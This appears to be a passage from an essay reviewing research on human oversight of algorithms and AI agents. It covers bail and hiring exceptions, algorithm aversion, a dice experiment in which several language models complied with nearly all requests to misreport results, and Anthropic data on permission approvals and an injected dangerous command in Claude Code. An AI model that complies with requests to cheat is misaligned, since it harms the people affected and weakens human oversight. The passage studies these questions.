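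Putting reviewers under more pressure may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

### Exceptions in hiring and medicine

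Hiring managers have a similar problem with job tests. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used records from 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed, because firms paid for weeks of training and half the hires left within about 99 days.

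The test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, so managers who had a test and were free to ignore it did better than managers with no test. But the 445 managers, who hired 91,000 people in this period, differed in how often they made exceptions by passing over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. Hires stayed for about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

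A manager might have good reasons to make more exceptions, for instance if the green applicants were weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by comparing applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month with the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. At the firms that recorded output, workers hired as exceptions didn't make up for leaving earlier by working faster.

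The records list who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may be second choices after a green applicant said no. The pattern remained when the researchers considered only months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this is less likely. The study compares managers with one another, so unlike the bail study, it doesn't give the share who improved on the test. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They mention a possible remedy from later work by Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm should cap the number of exceptions.

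The evidence on doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the guidelines had no justification that the researchers could measure, and many doctors did no better than random. But a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. One explanation is that they know when a guideline doesn't fit. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, AI predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information. In child welfare, there is some evidence that caseworkers who override a risk score can make decisions more accurate and reduce racial disparities.

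The share of people who make things worse by overruling an AI agent may not be nine in ten. The bail algorithm and the job test dealt with one kind of case repeatedly, and their designers could fit them to thousands of past results. An agent that handles a firm's correspondence meets far more varied problems, so there are probably more cases in which a person has decisive information that the agent lacks. But a language model can also take in a fact that nobody planned for. Telling the bail algorithm about a broken leg would do nothing, because it has no input for that information. A person who knows such a fact can tell an AI agent, and may then not need to overrule it.

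### Choosing before the tasks appear

Choosing in advance would avoid bad exceptions, but people can also choose badly in advance. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied statistical models. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a model's forecasts or to a human's, often their own, before they saw the cases to be forecast. Those who had watched the model at work were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

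According to Good's theorem, free information about the model's record can only help. Here it made people choose worse, because they reacted to the model's errors without comparing them properly with the human's. Suppose a model is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and a person in 40. Someone who has watched both may reject the model because they have seen it fail many times, even though it makes ten fewer errors per 100 cases.

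*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies with paid forecasts, in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests a compromise between committing and reviewing. A hotel could let its manager change the AI's room prices by up to $5, which limits the damage from bad exceptions and may make the manager more willing to accept the AI. But a real broken leg calls for a large correction, and taking $5 off the price won't be enough if the hotel's boiler has failed and the AI has no record of it.

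Knowing the subject can help or hinder people when they delegate, depending on how predictable the environment is. Zhao and Gao (2025), in *Experts, Novices, and AI*, ran an experiment in which people managing an investment portfolio could delegate to an AI. Novices benefited more than experts when the environment was fairly predictable, but experts benefited more when it was uncertain, and novices could then lose more by delegating badly. Perhaps experts interfere with an AI that is doing well in a calm market but notice sooner when conditions have changed. If so, a principal who can't judge the subject should be most cautious about delegating in unsettled conditions, even though that is when delegating is most tempting.

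People also seem to apply different standards to an adviser and a delegate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third gave reasons based on the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For instance, it might tell someone who put family first to take a promotion, because the money would help the children.

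For each of eight dilemmas, participants read the advisers' replies and said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the adviser that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that agreed with them on both. They then chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would do. This resembles delegation in advance, because participants could judge the advisers only by their past behavior.

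The preference for a contrary adviser disappeared in the new tasks, and many people wanted no adviser at all:

| What the adviser would do | Choices in which people refused all three |
|---|---|
| Be consulted | 12% |
| Draft a message for the person to review | 27% |
| Act for the person | 38% |

The rise from 12% to 38% is the clearest comparison because both figures come from the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. Those who let an adviser act chose each of the three about a third of the time, much as if they had picked at random, and showed no detectable preference for the one that matched their values. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will select a well-aligned delegate after seeing a few examples of its advice. The tasks were imaginary, though, and nobody suffered from a poor choice. The questionnaire may also have been a poor guide to what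 some participants would have wanted in a particular dilemma. Since the study didn't measure results, it can't show whether the people who refused were right.

### Instructions given before the outcome

When people instruct a delegate in advance, the form of the instruction can change what they ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this, most of them with a game of dice. In the first main study, 597 people each had ten rolls to report and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, in one of three ways:

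| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A rule for each number is the most explicit instruction possible, since it covers every outcome. Honesty under these rules was still about 20 percentage points lower than when people reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Either the machine or the early commitment could explain this drop, because both changed at once. The further drop to 15% must have come from the form of the instruction, since people who used the dial also committed early and relied on a machine. The dial let them ask for profit without ever stating that a 2 should become a 6.

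In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of which kind of instruction was available, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Most people now instruct an AI in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions that way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from an AI than from a human delegate. But human delegates often refused requests to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The most effective remedy was to end the instructions with a sentence explicitly forbidding misreporting the dice. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

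Those who cheated earned more, so whether they did better depends on what counts as a payoff. Always reporting a 6 would earn someone 60 cents, compared with an average of 35 cents for reporting honestly. Because cheating could gain people only 25 cents, the experiment can't show how they would behave if they were risking a job or a prosecution. Another experiment, on tax evasion, in which cheating harmed others, was closer to real life. An employer's staff who give an AI a broad target may get misconduct that they would not have committed themselves or spelled out in a rule. An AI may also be less likely than a human subordinate to object when the case arises.

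### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents have been able to choose in advance or judge each action, and most of those who judge each action rarely refuse one. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. They may be careless, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users reject far more of the plans that Claude presents before starting work (39%). A plan covers many actions, and the user has more information than the program about what the work is for.

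Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The automated check had let through only six of the commands that the testers refused. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Manual review alone is also a very slow way to catch dangerous commands. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds reviewing each one, it would take about 100 hours to catch one dangerous command at the testers' success rate.

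The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much safe work the check would delay. Anthropic both ran the study and sells the product.

Its data from real use shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which arrangement to use, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some of the gap.

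Many users had found ways to approve actions in advance. About 62% had at some point turned off approval requests or told the program not to ask again about commands. Nearly half had written rules that allowed certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid a hundred interruptions may not notice that they have delegated far more than those hundred actions.

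Experienced users approve fewer actions one at a time but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the next), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike working this way stop using the program, and those who stay were different from the start.

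Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models improved over those months, so this isn't evidence that intervening less led to better work.

About a third of interruptions supplied technical context that Claude lacked or corrected a mistake. These are the closest to Meehl's broken-leg case, because the user knows something that Claude doesn't. Claude also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when Claude can tell that information is missing, but it has no reason to ask about a fact it doesn't suspect.

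A user can interrupt an AI only while watching it, and the very longest stretches of uninterrupted AI work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. For most actions, correcting a mistake later is good enough. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Approving actions in advance is a better use of the user's attention for those few than for the rest.
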